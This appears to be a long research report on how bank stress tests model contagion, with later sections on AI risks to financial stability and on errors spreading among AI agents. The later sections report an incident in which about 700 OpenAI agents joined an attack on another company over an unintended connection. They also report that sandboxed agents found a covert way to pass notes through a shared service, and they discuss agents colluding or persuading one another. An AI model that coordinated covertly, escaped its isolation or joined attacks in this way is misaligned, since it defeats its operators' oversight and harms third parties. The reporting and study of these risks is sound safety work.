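Supervisors use stress tests to decide how much capital banks must hold, but the contagion part of the tests has had little documented influence on those decisions. The clearest examples of its use are a proposal for the market in which funds borrow against government bonds and a quick estimate of losses during a period of market turmoil. Central bankers who have reviewed their own tests find them valuable but say they take a lot of work and still miss some of the ways trouble spreads.

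### How a test result becomes a capital requirement

Two committees at the Bank of England use the results of its regular stress test. The Financial Policy Committee first sets the countercyclical capital buffer, extra capital that all banks build up as risks grow and that the committee can reduce in bad times. The Prudential Regulation Committee, which oversees the supervision of individual firms, then decides whether any bank needs an additional buffer of its own. The test is only one input to the first decision. According to the Bank of England's 2019 evaluation, it is the presumed starting point for the second, and the committee adjusts from there if the bank's balance sheet has changed or the bank's own tests reveal other dangers.

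The test deliberately leaves out one second-round effect, the credit crunch. A bank cannot reach the hurdle rate by cutting its lending beyond a certain point, because the Bank wants to know whether banks could keep lending through a recession. If they all hold enough capital to do so, no crunch should follow. The resulting buffers are therefore meant to prevent the losses a crunch would cause rather than to cover them.

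Models of contagion between banks may get a more direct role in policy decisions. *Review of the analytical framework supporting financial policy at the Bank* (Bush, Hüser and colleagues, 2025) suggests using models to estimate how severe stress would affect banks' capital buffers, to inform the quarterly decision on the countercyclical buffer. One candidate is a network model by Covi and Hüser, which includes losses on claims and fire sales. This is a staff proposal, and the committee would still have to decide how much weight to give the results.

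System-wide exercises are further removed from the capital requirements of individual firms. France's first exercise has no supervisory consequences for the firms that take part, according to *System-wide stress testing* (2026), a report to the G7 by the Banque de France and the Bank of England. The report suggests that firms take part more willingly when they know that supervisors will not use their answers to assess them individually. It also warns that firms may check voluntary answers less carefully than mandatory reports, so supervisors should verify any worrying sign before acting on it.

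Two international rules address contagion without using simulation results. The Basel Committee limits a bank's exposure to any one counterparty to a fixed share of its capital, usually 25%. It also identifies global systemically important banks, which must hold extra capital, by scoring each bank on indicators such as its size and how much it has lent to and borrowed from other financial firms. Simulations may have influenced the design of these rules, but neither rule changes when a module produces a new estimate.

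### Contagion work that led to something

The best-documented case concerns gilt repo, which is borrowing against British government bonds. The Bank of England's exercise with 50 firms found that many funds were counting on repo loans that banks would refuse. The Bank used the results to support a discussion paper on central clearing of gilt repo. Under central clearing, a central counterparty guarantees the loan, so a bank has less reason to worry about whether a particular fund will fail. The paper asks for views and is not binding, but the system-wide test helped start work on a possible rule.

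In a second case, Bank staff used an early version of a fire-sale model during the market volatility of April 2025 to estimate how much LDI funds had lost and how large the funds' resulting market activity might be. They had begun building the model from regulatory data and what they had learned from the 50 firms. The exercise had taken 17 months, from its launch in June 2023 to its final report, which was far too slow to produce estimates while the volatility was under way.

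Firms that took part in the British exercise told the authorities running it that they had later reviewed their assumptions about how other firms would behave in a crisis. They also reported improving their own stress tests, for example by estimating their needs for cash and collateral at the same time. Nobody has measured how much safer these changes made the firms.

In the European Union, a high-level group has recommended that the European Systemic Risk Board, which monitors risks across the EU's financial system, run top-down tests of the whole system as part of its mandate. The tests would become routine, but their purpose would be to detect weaknesses early, not to set requirements.

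### Who publishes a contagion figure?

Authorities differ in whether they put second-round losses in the official result, publish them separately or leave them out.

| Test | Who produces the official result | Second-round losses |
|---|---|---|
| Indonesia, 2017 | IMF staff | included, about 0.5 percentage points of the capital ratio |
| Bank of Japan | its own staff | includes some feedback between the financial system and the economy |
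| EU-wide test, 2025 | banks, using a common method | published separately by ECB staff, 29 basis points |
| Bank of England, 2025 | banks, with adjustments by Bank staff | no separate line for contagion between banks |
| US Federal Reserve, 2026 | its own staff | no contagion model among the listed model documents |

The Japanese entry describes the test as it stood in 2019. The purpose of each test probably explains much of the difference. The Bank of Japan wants to examine the whole system and publishes only combined results, so it can include an effect that can't be attributed to any one bank. The EU-wide test informs the supervision of each bank. A supervisor can ask a bank to explain its loan losses, but not a contagion loss that depends on other banks' books.

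The US test has the most direct consequences. The Federal Reserve uses its own models to project each large bank's losses and capital, and the results determine the bank's stress capital buffer, an extra requirement on top of the minimum. In 2019 the Federal Reserve was researching how shocks grow as they pass through the financial system. The model documents listed on its *Dodd-Frank Act Stress Tests 2026* (2026) page cover credit, market and operational losses, banks' revenue, and how these are combined. Judging by their titles, none describes a separate module for contagion between banks like the ECB's, though one of the models may capture part of the effect, perhaps in market losses.

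In February 2026 the Federal Reserve (2026) decided to keep the existing buffers until 2027 so that it could correct any faults in its models that public comments revealed. A contagion module would face the same scrutiny if its output set binding requirements, and its owners would have to defend figures such as how far prices fall in a fire sale.

### The 2019 evaluation of the Bank of England's tests

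In February 2018 the Bank of England's board asked the Bank's Independent Evaluation Office to examine whether the regular stress tests had met the aims published in 2015, how efficiently the Bank ran them and whether they still gave policymakers what they needed. The evaluators held about 90 interviews with staff, received 130 replies to a survey (a response rate of 35%) and sat in on meetings where staff discussed the results. They also interviewed committee members, outside economists and analysts, and the seven banks and building societies in the test, speaking to executives and non-executive directors separately.

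Dimitri Demekas, who had reviewed central banks' models in 2015, advised the evaluators and endorsed their findings. The evaluators' office reported directly to the chair of Court and worked at arm's length from the departments it examined, but it is part of the Bank. Its advisory group included some of the people responsible for the tests, among them Jack McKeown, who headed the stress testing strategy division and co-wrote the 2012 paper on RAMSI.

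The evaluators concluded that the tests provided a useful forward-looking view of banks' resilience and an orderly way to inform the two committees' decisions on capital. In some cases the tests had shown, without disrupting markets, that banks needed more capital. Banks and outside commentators were also broadly positive about the tests.

The evaluators found no evidence that the tests had missed any risk suited to the tests' framework. But that framework excluded the credit crunch described above, and the evaluation did not cover the system-wide simulations the Bank was developing. The favourable verdict is therefore good evidence about how the Bank handled first-round losses, but very limited evidence about contagion.

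#### What the tests cost

The Bank used the equivalent of 50 to 60 full-time staff a year to develop and run the tests, fewer than in earlier years. The official timetable lasted 11 months from the data cutoff to publication, and work on the scenario began the year before. The seven firms supplied 9 to 10 million data points per test and answered around 300 further questions. Almost all the firms questioned the volume of data, and some worried that the test was becoming a "compliance exercise".

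The evaluators also saw a risk that firms keen to pass the Bank's test would neglect their own stress tests. Firms already tended to base their internal scenarios on the Bank's, and so might not look hard for weaknesses specific to their business. This could also make the system more fragile, because banks that prepare for the same scenario may all be unprepared for a different one.

Some outsiders doubted that the Bank would stick to its own rules in a crisis. The scenario is supposed to become harsher as risks build and milder once they have materialised, but by 2019 the Bank had not had to apply this in a downturn. The evaluators recommended that the committees work through such a case in advance.

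#### Which models the Bank should build

In 2015 the Bank planned to build models of feedback and amplification and, in time, to give its own models more weight relative to the banks'. By 2019 it had models for areas such as mortgages, commercial property and pensions, and some models of how certain shocks grow as they pass through the system. In other key areas, staff still checked the banks' projections with spreadsheets and expert judgement. Maintaining existing models could take up a significant part of the modelling effort.

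The evaluators advised the Bank to choose fewer priorities and to judge each model by how much it helped staff and policymakers during a test. They also suggested investing where the Bank had a clear advantage over the banks. That advantage is clearer in modelling contagion than in modelling mortgages.

In its response to the evaluation, the Bank of England (2019) accepted all ten recommendations. It said that its own models should complement the banks' models, not replace them. Their two main uses were to check the banks' results against past crises and different assumptions, and to simulate how stress could spread between institutions across the whole financial system, including firms outside the regular test.

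The evaluators had also noticed that as the banks' results improved, the Bank's publications gave less prominence to the uncertainty around those results. The Bank promised to record the judgements that could materially change a result, and to publish the record if this fitted the disclosure principles it was about to write. Such a record would be especially useful for a contagion model, because its results depend so much on judgement.

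### Why the Bank now wants to rely less on asking firms

Six years later, Bush and colleagues wrote that stress tests take a lot of resources and may still not fully capture feedback loops within the financial system or between it and the economy. Their review covers the analysis behind all the Financial Policy Committee's work. Its main proposal on risk is a map of the financial system that staff would build up over time.

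The map starts from the services that households and businesses need, such as loans, insurance, pensions and payments, and traces them back to the firms and markets that supply them. Staff would then record weaknesses within single firms, such as heavy borrowing, and weaknesses that arise from how firms relate to one another, such as many holding the same assets or depending on a single supplier. Bush and colleagues call these the depth and the width of the system's vulnerabilities.

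Bush and colleagues' comparison of LDI funds with private equity shows what the map adds. LDI funds own about 10% of the gilt market and follow very similar strategies, so a sharp rise in gilt yields can force many of them to sell at once. The funds already tested themselves against such a rise, but left out the price falls that their own selling would cause. Bush and colleagues see correcting this as a task for financial stability policy. Private equity investors usually cannot withdraw their money on demand, so runs and fire sales are less likely. But companies backed by private equity or private credit funds account for around 10% of private-sector employment in Britain, and problems in private equity are more likely to reach the economy through company failures and lost finance.

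A dashboard of indicators would track the weaknesses on the map. For scenarios, the review plans several models:

- An extended version of Covi and Hüser's model, for recessions. It simulates company defaults and their effect on banks and insurers, and staff are exploring adding investment funds.
- A desk-based model of market shocks and fire sales, the one whose early version staff used in April 2025.
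- Possibly a network model of trading in bonds, gilt repo and derivatives. It would use transaction records, which may give an incomplete picture of what each firm holds.

Where no model exists, staff would use rules of thumb, market intelligence or firms' answers, and feed the result of each step into the next. This way, staff could trace a shock all the way to households and businesses, though they might miss interactions that a single model would capture.

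Speed and cost are the reasons for relying less on industry exercises. With models, staff can rerun a scenario as the financial system changes, or change one assumption at a time, without asking 50 firms to start again. Bush and colleagues still want firms to check the models' assumptions about behaviour, and would keep full exercises for parts of the system that staff do not understand well enough to model.

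They acknowledge that the planned models stop at results such as asset prices and do not trace the effects back from the economy to the banks. The models are also less useful for judging what a policy costs in normal times, which matters because the committee must not act in ways that it expects to damage long-term growth. A contagion model may show how much a larger buffer would help in a crisis, but the committee also needs to know what the buffer would cost when there is no crisis.

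### What central banks told the G7 about system-wide tests

For their May 2026 report, staff at the Banque de France and the Bank of England drew on their institutions' experience of running such exercises, models from the ECB and the Bank of Canada, and a G7 workshop held that March. They believe the main benefit is seeing how firms' reactions combine, particularly over days or weeks, when cash shortages spread through several markets at once. The exercises also give authorities information that routine reports lack, such as what each firm expects the others to do.

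Fund managers in the British exercise said that investors withdraw money to meet their own cash needs, to rebalance their portfolios, and in response to poor performance. The Bank of England has since improved its models by adding all three motives.

The report acknowledges that tests relying on firms' own projections take significantly more resources than model-based ones, especially for the firms. Staff have to design forms, reconcile answers based on different assumptions and arrange secure ways to share confidential data, often with other regulators. By the time they have collected and cleaned the data, market conditions may have changed. Unlike the 2019 evaluation, the report doesn't say how many staff are involved. It recommends combining models with firms' answers, as the French exercise does.

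Some gaps remain however much staff spend, because participation may be voluntary and important foreign firms may stay out. A test limited to one country also covers only part of a global market. The paper finds that a test across many countries is harder to run and allows less close engagement with each firm.

Like earlier reviewers, the authors object that firms in contagion models follow fixed rules. They add two other drawbacks:

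- The flows of money and assets often don't add up across the whole system.
- The fire-sale formulas don't specify who buys. They assume that somebody outside the model has enough money, which is hard to defend in a model that claims to include the whole system.

The formulas also fit the data reasonably well only when sales are much smaller than the market can absorb. For larger sales, they may overestimate the price fall or give the same fall regardless of the sale's size. The estimates are therefore least reliable for the largest fire sales, which matter most in a crisis.

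The French exercise, which began in October 2025 and was due to finish in the summer of 2026, may help to show how far the British results depended on the scenario. The British scenario included the failure of a hedge fund, which drove much of the banks' reluctance to lend to other funds. The French scenario is a ten-day market shock of one-in-a-thousand severity, with no stated cause. If French banks hold back as much as British ones did, the hedge fund's failure cannot be the whole explanation.

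## How have authorities stretched stress tests to cover cyber incidents and AI in markets?

Supervisors already run stress tests of cyberattacks, but most assess only whether each bank could restore its own systems. European central bank economists have proposed combining these tests with contagion models. Work on AI in markets is at an earlier stage. In 2026 the Bank of England was studying simulated markets run by AI agents, AI systems that act with limited human direction. As of October, it had not decided whether to hold a system-wide exercise on AI.

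### How an attack on one bank reaches others

*Cyber resilience stress testing from a macroprudential perspective* (Vermeulen, Sydow and colleagues, 2025) describes three channels through which a cyberattack can spread. The operational channel runs through services that many firms share. In February 2023 a ransomware attack stopped ION, a supplier of trading software, from processing transactions, which disrupted firms in the United States and the EU. The financial channel runs through firms' business with each other. In November 2023 ransomware paralysed the American financial services arm of the Chinese bank ICBC, which handled trades for other firms, and the disruption reached the market for US government debt. The confidence channel runs through customers who hear about an attack and move their money.

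An outage can leave a bank short of cash before anyone has lost any money. Suppose Bank B starts the day with 8 in cash, expects 20 from Bank A and 10 from other banks, and has to pay out 30. If an attack stops A from sending payments, B has only 18 and is 12 short. A is solvent and still intends to pay, so a contagion loop that checks only capital would not detect the problem. But if B delays its own payments, the shortage spreads to the banks waiting for them. Vermeulen and colleagues cite a Federal Reserve Bank of New York estimate that an attack on one of the five largest participants in the US wholesale payment system would affect, on average, 38% of the network, measured by bank assets.

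Attackers can also choose when to strike, and a bank that is already short of cash during a market crash has much less time to repair its systems. Vermeulen and colleagues mention Volt Typhoon, a group allegedly sponsored by China that, according to US agencies, has kept hidden access to some American infrastructure for at least five years. They therefore recommend testing an attack under several sets of market conditions.

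### Banks test their systems and supervisors model the losses

In the bottom-up part of the proposed test, each firm assumes that an attack has succeeded and reports how it would keep its main services going and recover. Several authorities already run tests like this. For its 2022 test, the Bank of England assumed an attack that corrupted retail payment data. The ECB tested 109 banks in 2024 and used the findings in its annual review of each bank, but they did not affect its capital guidance. It concluded that the banks had recovery plans but still needed to improve them.

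The top-down part is a contagion model with rules for runs and fire sales. One of the proposal's authors, Sydow, also worked on the ECB's ISA tool. Combining the two parts would work roughly like this:

1. Firms report how they would respond to the attack and what they expect others to do.
2. Supervisors turn the answers into a financial shock, such as late payments, withdrawn deposits or a fall in prices.
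3. The top-down model passes the shock between firms, including some that were not in the first part.
4. Supervisors use the results to check the firms' assumptions and to set the size of losses in the next bottom-up test.

The second step is the hardest because a bank can report that its payments would stop for two days, but no accounting rule turns that outage into a loss for its neighbours, as the loss given default does for an unpaid loan. Vermeulen and colleagues expect the firms' answers to be mainly qualitative, and suggest designing the shock with the usual methods for market scenarios while keeping it consistent with the story of the attack. Much of the final figure would therefore depend on judgement.

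The proposal also acknowledges that cyber risk may not be monetary at all, and that red-team exercises, in which friendly hackers stage attacks, may be better than stress tests at finding weak points in a bank's systems. The operational channel needs new kinds of model, which may have to include infrastructure outside finance, such as power or telecoms. Existing fire-sale formulas assume that markets are open, so they don't apply when the trading platform has failed and nobody can sell. The proposal therefore calls for each test to start from a clear objective, and says the main result is unlikely to be a CET1 ratio.

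Top-down studies have so far found that a cyber incident could become a systemic crisis, but only in rather extreme conditions. A Dutch study looked at trouble in the euro area's main payment system and at a bank run set off by an attack. A 2020 analysis by the European Systemic Risk Board (ESRB) found that a crisis would require several things to go wrong together, including a loss of confidence. No systemic cyber crisis has happened yet, so researchers cannot check these results against one. The results also depend on assumptions about how easily customers panic, which were the least solid part of RAMSI too.

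### What official bodies list as AI risks in finance

Three official bodies have listed ways AI could threaten financial stability. *Artificial Intelligence and Financial Stability* (Rodríguez Fernández, 2026) summarises the lists from the Financial Stability Board (FSB), which coordinates financial regulators internationally, and the ESRB's scientific committee. The committee assessed eleven features of AI and picked five that could significantly amplify systemic risk. The third list comes from the Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee. The table roughly matches up entries across the three lists.

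| Danger | FSB | ESRB scientific committee | Bank of England committee |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shared suppliers | dependence on third parties | concentration and barriers to entry | operational risks at AI service providers |
| Similar behaviour | correlated markets | uniform models | AI in financial markets |
| Bad decisions | model risk | overreliance and excessive trust | AI in core decisions of banks and insurers |
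| Attacks | cyber risk | – | changing cyber threats |
| Pace | – | speed | – |
| Poor visibility | – | difficulty of monitoring | – |

The evidence is strongest for shared suppliers. In Britain, the three largest providers supplied 44% of the third-party AI models that financial firms used in 2024, up from 18% in 2022. According to the Treasury Committee's *Oral evidence* (2025), Jonathan Hall, an external member of the Financial Policy Committee, told MPs that the top three providers of the services behind the models had almost 75% of the cloud market among these firms and around 30% of the data market.

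Hall saw two ways for AI trading to go wrong. In one, a flawed model looks good until conditions change. Supervisors could reduce this danger by making managers examine their models and keep an off switch. In the other, the models work so well that firms using them win business from those that don't, until most of the market trades in the same way. A shock then makes everyone leave at the same time. He compared this with Long-Term Capital Management, an American hedge fund that nearly collapsed in 1998 after Russia defaulted. He said its model had not become wrong, but its positions were far too large. A supervisor who inspected firms one at a time could miss this second danger, because each firm's model would look excellent. Hall said it was hard to monitor because supervisors would have to measure how diverse the whole market was.

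### MPs asked for an AI stress test

The MPs asked Hall whether the authorities had planned for a market crash driven by AI. He replied that the system-wide test had not been about AI, but that the Bank could definitely use an AI scenario in a future one. The Treasury Committee's *Artificial intelligence in financial services* (2026), published on 20 January, recommended that the Bank and the Financial Conduct Authority "must conduct AI-specific stress testing" to prepare firms for market shocks caused by AI.

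Sarah Breeden, the Bank's deputy governor for financial stability, replied on 1 April in *Response to TSC inquiry report on AI in financial services* (Breeden, 2026). She rejected the committee's charge that the Bank was taking a "wait and see" approach and agreed that stress tests were valuable. She said the Bank would make sure its existing stress tests covered a wide range of AI outcomes and would add AI scenarios to its cyber and operational tests, but she did not promise a separate AI test. The Bank was also working with foreign authorities on simulations to find out when AI trading agents might herd into the same trades. That work could explore preventing herding by changing the goals that firms give their agents. The committee's chair, Meg Hillier, said the Bank was "grasping the nettle to some extent", according to Computer Weekly's *Finance regulators to address AI risks*.

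The Bank had made some progress on each strand by late November 2026.

| Work | Stage |
|---|---|
| Analysis of how AI could affect the economy and markets | under way in April |
| AI scenarios for cyber and operational tests | in preparation in April; an industry group that the Bank co-chairs had published two, about attackers using AI |
| Simulated markets with AI portfolio managers | under way in November |
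| AI shock within the private-markets exercise | first round nearly finished in October |
| System-wide exercise about AI | one of several options in October |

The Bank runs the simulations, called Project Logos, with the Innovation Hub of the Bank for International Settlements, according to Business Quarter's *Bank warns over autonomous financial AI* (2026). AI agents act as portfolio managers in the simulations, but the article gives no results. The private-markets exercise treats AI as a source of losses for investors, with a scenario that includes a fall in the value of AI companies and a setback to AI development. It does not test how AI traders would behave. Claims Journal's *Bank of England Considers Stress Testing AI's Effect on the Financial Sector* (2026) attributes its news of the next exercise to unnamed people.

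If the Bank waits until AI agents are common before it tests them, the results may come too late. It took 17 months to run its first system-wide exercise, and Breeden warned in April 2026 that the risks could grow rapidly. There is still a case for waiting, because the Financial Policy Committee judged in November that the use of agents in systemically important functions was limited. In a survey that the Bank and the Financial Conduct Authority published in October, 80% of the firms that answered in full used agents to support decisions that people still controlled. Only 46% had agents that could act within set restrictions, 22% had agents with conditional autonomy, and 2% had agents with broad autonomy. The Straits Times' *AI valuations could see ‘sharper correction’, Bank of England warns* also reported that the Bank's governor, Andrew Bailey, wrote in September that understanding and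 testing must come before regulation.

### What simulated AI investors do in a run

Researchers have already published smaller simulations. Anand, Kazinnik and colleagues (2026), in *Financial stability in the age of artificial intelligence*, simulated AI investors in a mutual fund and recorded what share withdrew their money at different levels of economic strength.

A fund can suffer a run, much as a bank can. Suppose ten investors each have 10 in a fund that has to sell assets at a 20% discount to repay anyone who leaves today, while those who stay earn 10% on whatever is left. If two investors leave, the fund sells assets worth 25 to pay them, and the other eight end up with 10.3 each, more than the 10 they would have got by leaving. If three leave, the remaining seven get only 9.8 each and would have done better to leave too. Each investor should therefore stay if they expect at most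 two others to leave, and otherwise leave, so whether a run happens depends on what the investors expect of one another.

The simulation compared two types of AI agents. Q-learning agents, which learn by trial and error which action pays best, tended to act together, with nearly all staying or nearly all leaving. Sometimes they ran when the fundamentals didn't justify it. Agents based on large language models (LLMs), the technology behind chatbots, reasoned about the situation and did not panic unnecessarily. But they formed different beliefs about what the others would do, so some left and some stayed, and total withdrawals were harder to predict, according to Mint's *Recall Black Monday?*, a newspaper column about the study. In the fictional fund, an LLM investor who expected one withdrawal would stay, while another who expected four would leave.

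Anand and colleagues conclude that stability may depend as much on the type of AI as on the economy. Stress testers could therefore replace ISA's rule for withdrawals from funds with one for each type of AI investor and see how much ISA's estimate of 29 basis points changes. They would also need to know which type of AI real investors use.

Hansen and Lee (2025), in *Financial Stability Implications of Generative AI*, repeated classic laboratory experiments on herding with LLMs in place of people. The LLMs herded less than the human participants had, which is mildly reassuring about panic. Uniform models remain a worry, however, because herding in these experiments means ignoring private information to follow the crowd. A thousand agents running on the same model could all read the same news and sell the same bond without following one another.

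The two studies suggest that trading agents built on LLMs may be less prone to panic than many people fear. But both put agents in simplified settings with rules the researchers chose, so they are weak evidence about agents that manage real money. In November 2026, Hall was still warning that AI trading agents could collude, amplify price swings and threaten the supply of willing buyers and sellers (Jakubowski, 2026, *Bank of England warns AI trading agents could amplify market stress*).

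### Which of these dangers need a link between firms?

An exposure matrix can represent a danger only if trouble spreads from one firm to another through a link between them. It can directly represent debts that go unpaid after an outage. A similar matrix can represent late payments by showing how much each bank expects to receive from each other bank in a day, instead of how much it has lent.

A contagion module can represent a shared supplier with some adjustment. Suppose the fictional banks A, B and C have capital of 4, 6 and 10 and have not lent to one another. All three use the same AI service, and an outage costs each of them 5. A fails, while B and C survive with 1 and 5. The matrix of interbank loans contains only zeros, so the module would find no contagion. If the modeller adds the supplier as a fourth firm and gives each bank an exposure of 5 to it, the module's usual loop produces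 the right losses and traces them to the supplier.

But the 5 is much harder to establish than the size of a loan, because it depends on how long the outage lasts and whether the bank has a backup that can handle the volume. The Bank of England asks firms about this in its cyber and operational test. Hall told the MPs that the test also brings firms together because each tends to do what is best for itself, for example when deciding how soon to reconnect to others after an attack.

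Firms that use similar AI models can act alike without any link between them. Two firms could buy AI from different suppliers whose models had learned from the same data, and both could sell the same bonds on the same morning. Similarly, attackers can exploit a flaw in widely used software at many banks that have no dealings with one another. Modellers have to build these common causes into the initial shock or into the rules for how firms behave. ECB staff did something similar when they simulated counterparties that tend to fail together.

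Extra capital at firm A also protects firm B if losses pass from A to B, but it does nothing for B if the same model flaw hits both. In that case, supervisors would do better to encourage firms to use different models.

Many real episodes would involve both correlated behaviour and contagion, for example if similar AI models made several funds sell at once and set off a fire sale. A fire-sale module can calculate the resulting losses, but only if the modeller has already assumed that the funds will sell together.

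The remaining entries in the official lists, speed and poor visibility, make any of the channels harder to model but are not channels themselves. ISA calculates losses over a quarter, and the Bank's first system-wide exercise used daily steps. In the flash crashes that Hall mentioned, prices collapse so suddenly that even a daily model could miss the crash entirely.

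## Can failures spreading among AI agents be modelled as losses spreading among banks?

Failures spreading among AI agents can be modelled only partly as losses spreading among banks. Agents depend on one another and on shared tools and suppliers, much as banks depend on their borrowers, so a modeller can map those links and trace them step by step to find which agents a failure affects next. But agents have nothing that works like capital. Creditors also divide a failed bank's shortfall between them, whereas a faulty output can reach every recipient in full, so epidemic models fit this kind of spread better than debt models do.

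The evidence so far comes from small experiments and one large accident. In a 2026 experiment, an error planted in one agent spread to the whole team in five of six systems. In July 2026, about 700 of OpenAI's agents joined an attack on another company, coordinating it over a connection OpenAI had not meant them to have.

### What each part of a module would become

Nagaraj and Lee (2026), in *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability*, translated the standard formula for expected credit losses into terms that suit AI agents. Both work for the Federal Reserve, but the paper is preliminary, gives only their own views and uses illustrative numbers. Their formula is

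expected harm = probability of a harmful action × severity × reach

These replace the probability of default, the loss given default and the exposure. The table adds the other parts of a contagion module.

| Part of the module | Nearest candidate for AI agents | Fit |
|---|---|---|
| Node | a deployed agent, or a model or supplier that many agents share | good |
| Exposure | what an agent can damage through delegated tasks, permissions or shared memory | partial, with no common unit |
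| Failure threshold | the first harmful action | weak |
| Loss given default | the share of the damage that nobody catches and repairs | partial |
| Capital | none | none |
| Fire sale | overload of a service that many agents use | weak |
| Loss of confidence | operators switching off every agent that runs the same model as a failed one | weak |

Exposure is the easiest part to find data for, because operators know which accounts and files an agent can open. It should be measured by what the agent could reach under attack, so an agent that normally spends 200 on a company card with a limit of 10,000 has an exposure of 10,000. Bank regulators treat unused credit lines in a similar way, since customers tend to draw on them when they are in trouble. Exposure through shared memory is harder to record, because an agent that writes a wrong address into a shared file exposes every agent that later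 reads the file, including agents not yet launched.

For the threshold, Nagaraj and Lee start from the chance h that an agent does something harmful at any one step, and the number of steps T that it takes before someone reviews its work:

probability of at least one harmful action = 1 − (1 − h)ᵀ

At a 0.1% chance per step, the formula gives a probability of 9.5% over 100 steps and 18.1% over 200. (Nagaraj and Lee write that doubling the steps more than doubles the probability when h is small, but their formula gives slightly less than double.) An agent may cross this threshold without any visible change. When a bank fails, it stops paying its creditors, and they notice. An agent that has made a harmful mistake usually keeps working, so the modeller can't mark it as failed until somebody checks what it did.

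For AI agents, the equivalent of loss given default is the harm left after detection and repair. If operators catch 80% of harmful actions in time and can repair 90% of those, they undo 72% of the harm and 28% remains. An attacker makes all of these factors worse at once by provoking harmful actions, hiding them and widening the agent's access. In one of Nagaraj and Lee's simulations, expected harm was 2.1 times the product of the factors' averages.

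In a fire sale, banks' losses spread through the falling price of assets they hold in common. AI agents don't sell common assets, so the nearest equivalent is congestion. In early July 2026, heavy activity by OpenAI's agents knocked out an internal service that supplied them with software, so an agent could lose the service because of what others were doing. Engineers can measure how a service slows down as load rises, whereas RAMSI's modellers could not measure how sales affected the price of corporate bonds. The equivalent of a loss of confidence in banks would be operators seeing one agent fail and switching off all the healthy ones like it. Among the agents themselves, too much confidence in one another may be the greater danger.

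#### Why nothing replaces capital

Capital protects a bank because it is measured in the same unit as losses, a pound of it covers a loss from any source, and later income can make up for lost money. Nagaraj and Lee argue that none of these conditions holds for harm caused by agents. A leaked customer record and a mistaken payment have no common unit. Time that staff spend reviewing actions can't be used to reverse them, and nobody can retrieve leaked data.

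They therefore want operators to make irreversible actions impossible for the agent in advance. In their model, no amount of detection or repair can bring irreversible harm below a strict limit. But much of that result follows from their assumption that review can't intercept an irreversible action. A manager who must approve each payment before it leaves can intercept one, and that approval has to be counted as prevention in the model.

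A bank's capital both pays for a loss and keeps it from spreading further. An AI agent's operator can hold money to compensate victims, but that money doesn't stop a fault from reaching the next agent. The tool for stopping it is a check on incoming messages. Losses use up capital, whereas a good check can reject the hundredth bad message as easily as the first, though it may also let the first one through.

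### Splitting a loss and copying a mistake

In the clearing calculation, the fictional Bank A fell short by 1, and its two creditors lost 0.67 and 0.33. With five equal creditors, each would have lost 0.2, and the losses would have spread no further if each had more than 0.2 in capital. But an agent that sends a wrong figure to five others passes the whole error to each of them.

What matters then is how many of the recipients act on it:

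new cases per case = recipients per agent × chance that each one acts on the fault

As an illustration, if a faulty agent has five recipients and each has a 10% chance of picking up the fault, each case leads to 0.5 new ones on average, and the fault dies out. At 30%, each case leads to 1.5, and the number of cases grows.

| Round | New cases at 10% | New cases at 30% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 1.5 |
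| 2 | 0.25 | 2.25 |
| 3 | 0.13 | 3.4 |
| 5 | 0.03 | 7.6 |
| 10 | 0.001 | 58 |
| Total after ten rounds, with the first case | 2 | 171 |

The tipping point is a 20% chance, at which each case causes one new case on average. Luck matters early on. Even at 30%, there is a 17% chance that none of the first agent's five recipients picks up the fault, and about a third of faults die out before spreading widely. Growth also slows once messages start reaching agents that already have the fault. In a large population with random links, a fault that takes off at an average of 1.5 new cases per case eventually reaches about 58% of the agents.

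Nagaraj and Lee also multiply links by the chance that each one passes on trouble. In their model, trouble can spread between agents by technical routes, such as a shared password, or by persuasion, where a compromised agent asks another to do something and makes the request look authorised. The new cases from the two routes are added together. If each case leads to 0.5 new cases by the technical route and 0.6 by persuasion, trouble would die out on either route alone, but the total of 1.1 means it can keep spreading. Two groups of agents may therefore still be connected after an operator cuts the technical links between them.

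Some bank models are closer to this than others. The number that Bardoscia and colleagues proposed for tracking write-downs between banks plays the same role, and its tipping point is also 1. In RAMSI, a loss of confidence also hit every similar bank, with nothing divided between them. The clearing calculation, which is the most rigorous part of the banking work, transfers worst to AI agents.

### What experiments have measured

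*From Spark to Fire* (2026) tested how far one error spreads among AI agents. The researchers put a false statement in the instructions of the first agent in a team, then measured what fraction of the team had adopted it after each message. They repeated this in six frameworks (software kits for making several agents work together). In five of them the error reached every agent, including in set-ups where some agents were assigned to review the others' work. In frameworks that pass work along a chain, the error advanced one agent at a time.

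Repetition helped the error spread. An agent with a 30% chance of accepting a claim each time it hears it has a 66% chance of accepting it at least once from three colleagues, if each exposure works independently. A reviewer who hears the same error from everyone is poorly placed to catch it. In a loosely similar way, Bank A can fail from several losses when it would have survived any one of them. The experiment started with the error already in place, though, so it measured how errors spread but not how often they begin.

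An error can also shrink as it spreads, because an agent may notice and correct it. *Hallucination Cascade* (2026) proposes a way to measure both amplification and attenuation, defined as a rise or fall in the level of false claims from one step in a chain of agents to the next. Each agent sees the original question and all the earlier answers. Each answer's score combines a comparison with reference material and another language model's judgement, which counts for more where the references are thin. The measured loss is therefore an estimate, unlike a bank's loss on an unpaid loan, which is a sum of money in its accounts.

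*From Local Errors to System Failures* (Yu, Lu and colleagues, 2026) presents the nearest thing to a contagion module for agents. Its method measures how single agents respond to faulty input, separating how the input is put together from how the agent processes it, and uses those measurements to predict how errors will spread through the whole system. The paper tests the method on three base models, six workflows and ten sets of knowledge and reasoning tasks. The average rank correlation between predicted and actual results was 0.84, where 1 would mean a perfect ranking, compared with 0.47 for a regression that predicted the outcome directly.

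That is better validation than most bank modules have had. The test shows that the method can rank conditions by how badly errors spread, but not that it can predict how much damage each would suffer. All three base models are also from the Qwen family, so the test can't show whether the method works for a team that mixes models from different developers.

These experiments cover only part of what can go wrong, namely agents passing on mistakes. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond et al., 2025) includes a case study of falsehoods and bias spreading through AI networks, but it lists network effects as one of seven risk factors, along with selection pressures, information asymmetries and others. It sorts the failures themselves into miscoordination, conflict and collusion. A contagion module would not help with collusion, because none of the agents has failed when they collude successfully.

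### The July 2026 incident

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well its models could exploit flaws in software. It launched tens of thousands of agents, each in an environment meant to be isolated, without some of the safeguards used in its public products, to measure the models' full abilities. Some tasks were impossible. The agents all used one internal service to install software, and some discovered that they could leave each other notes in it.

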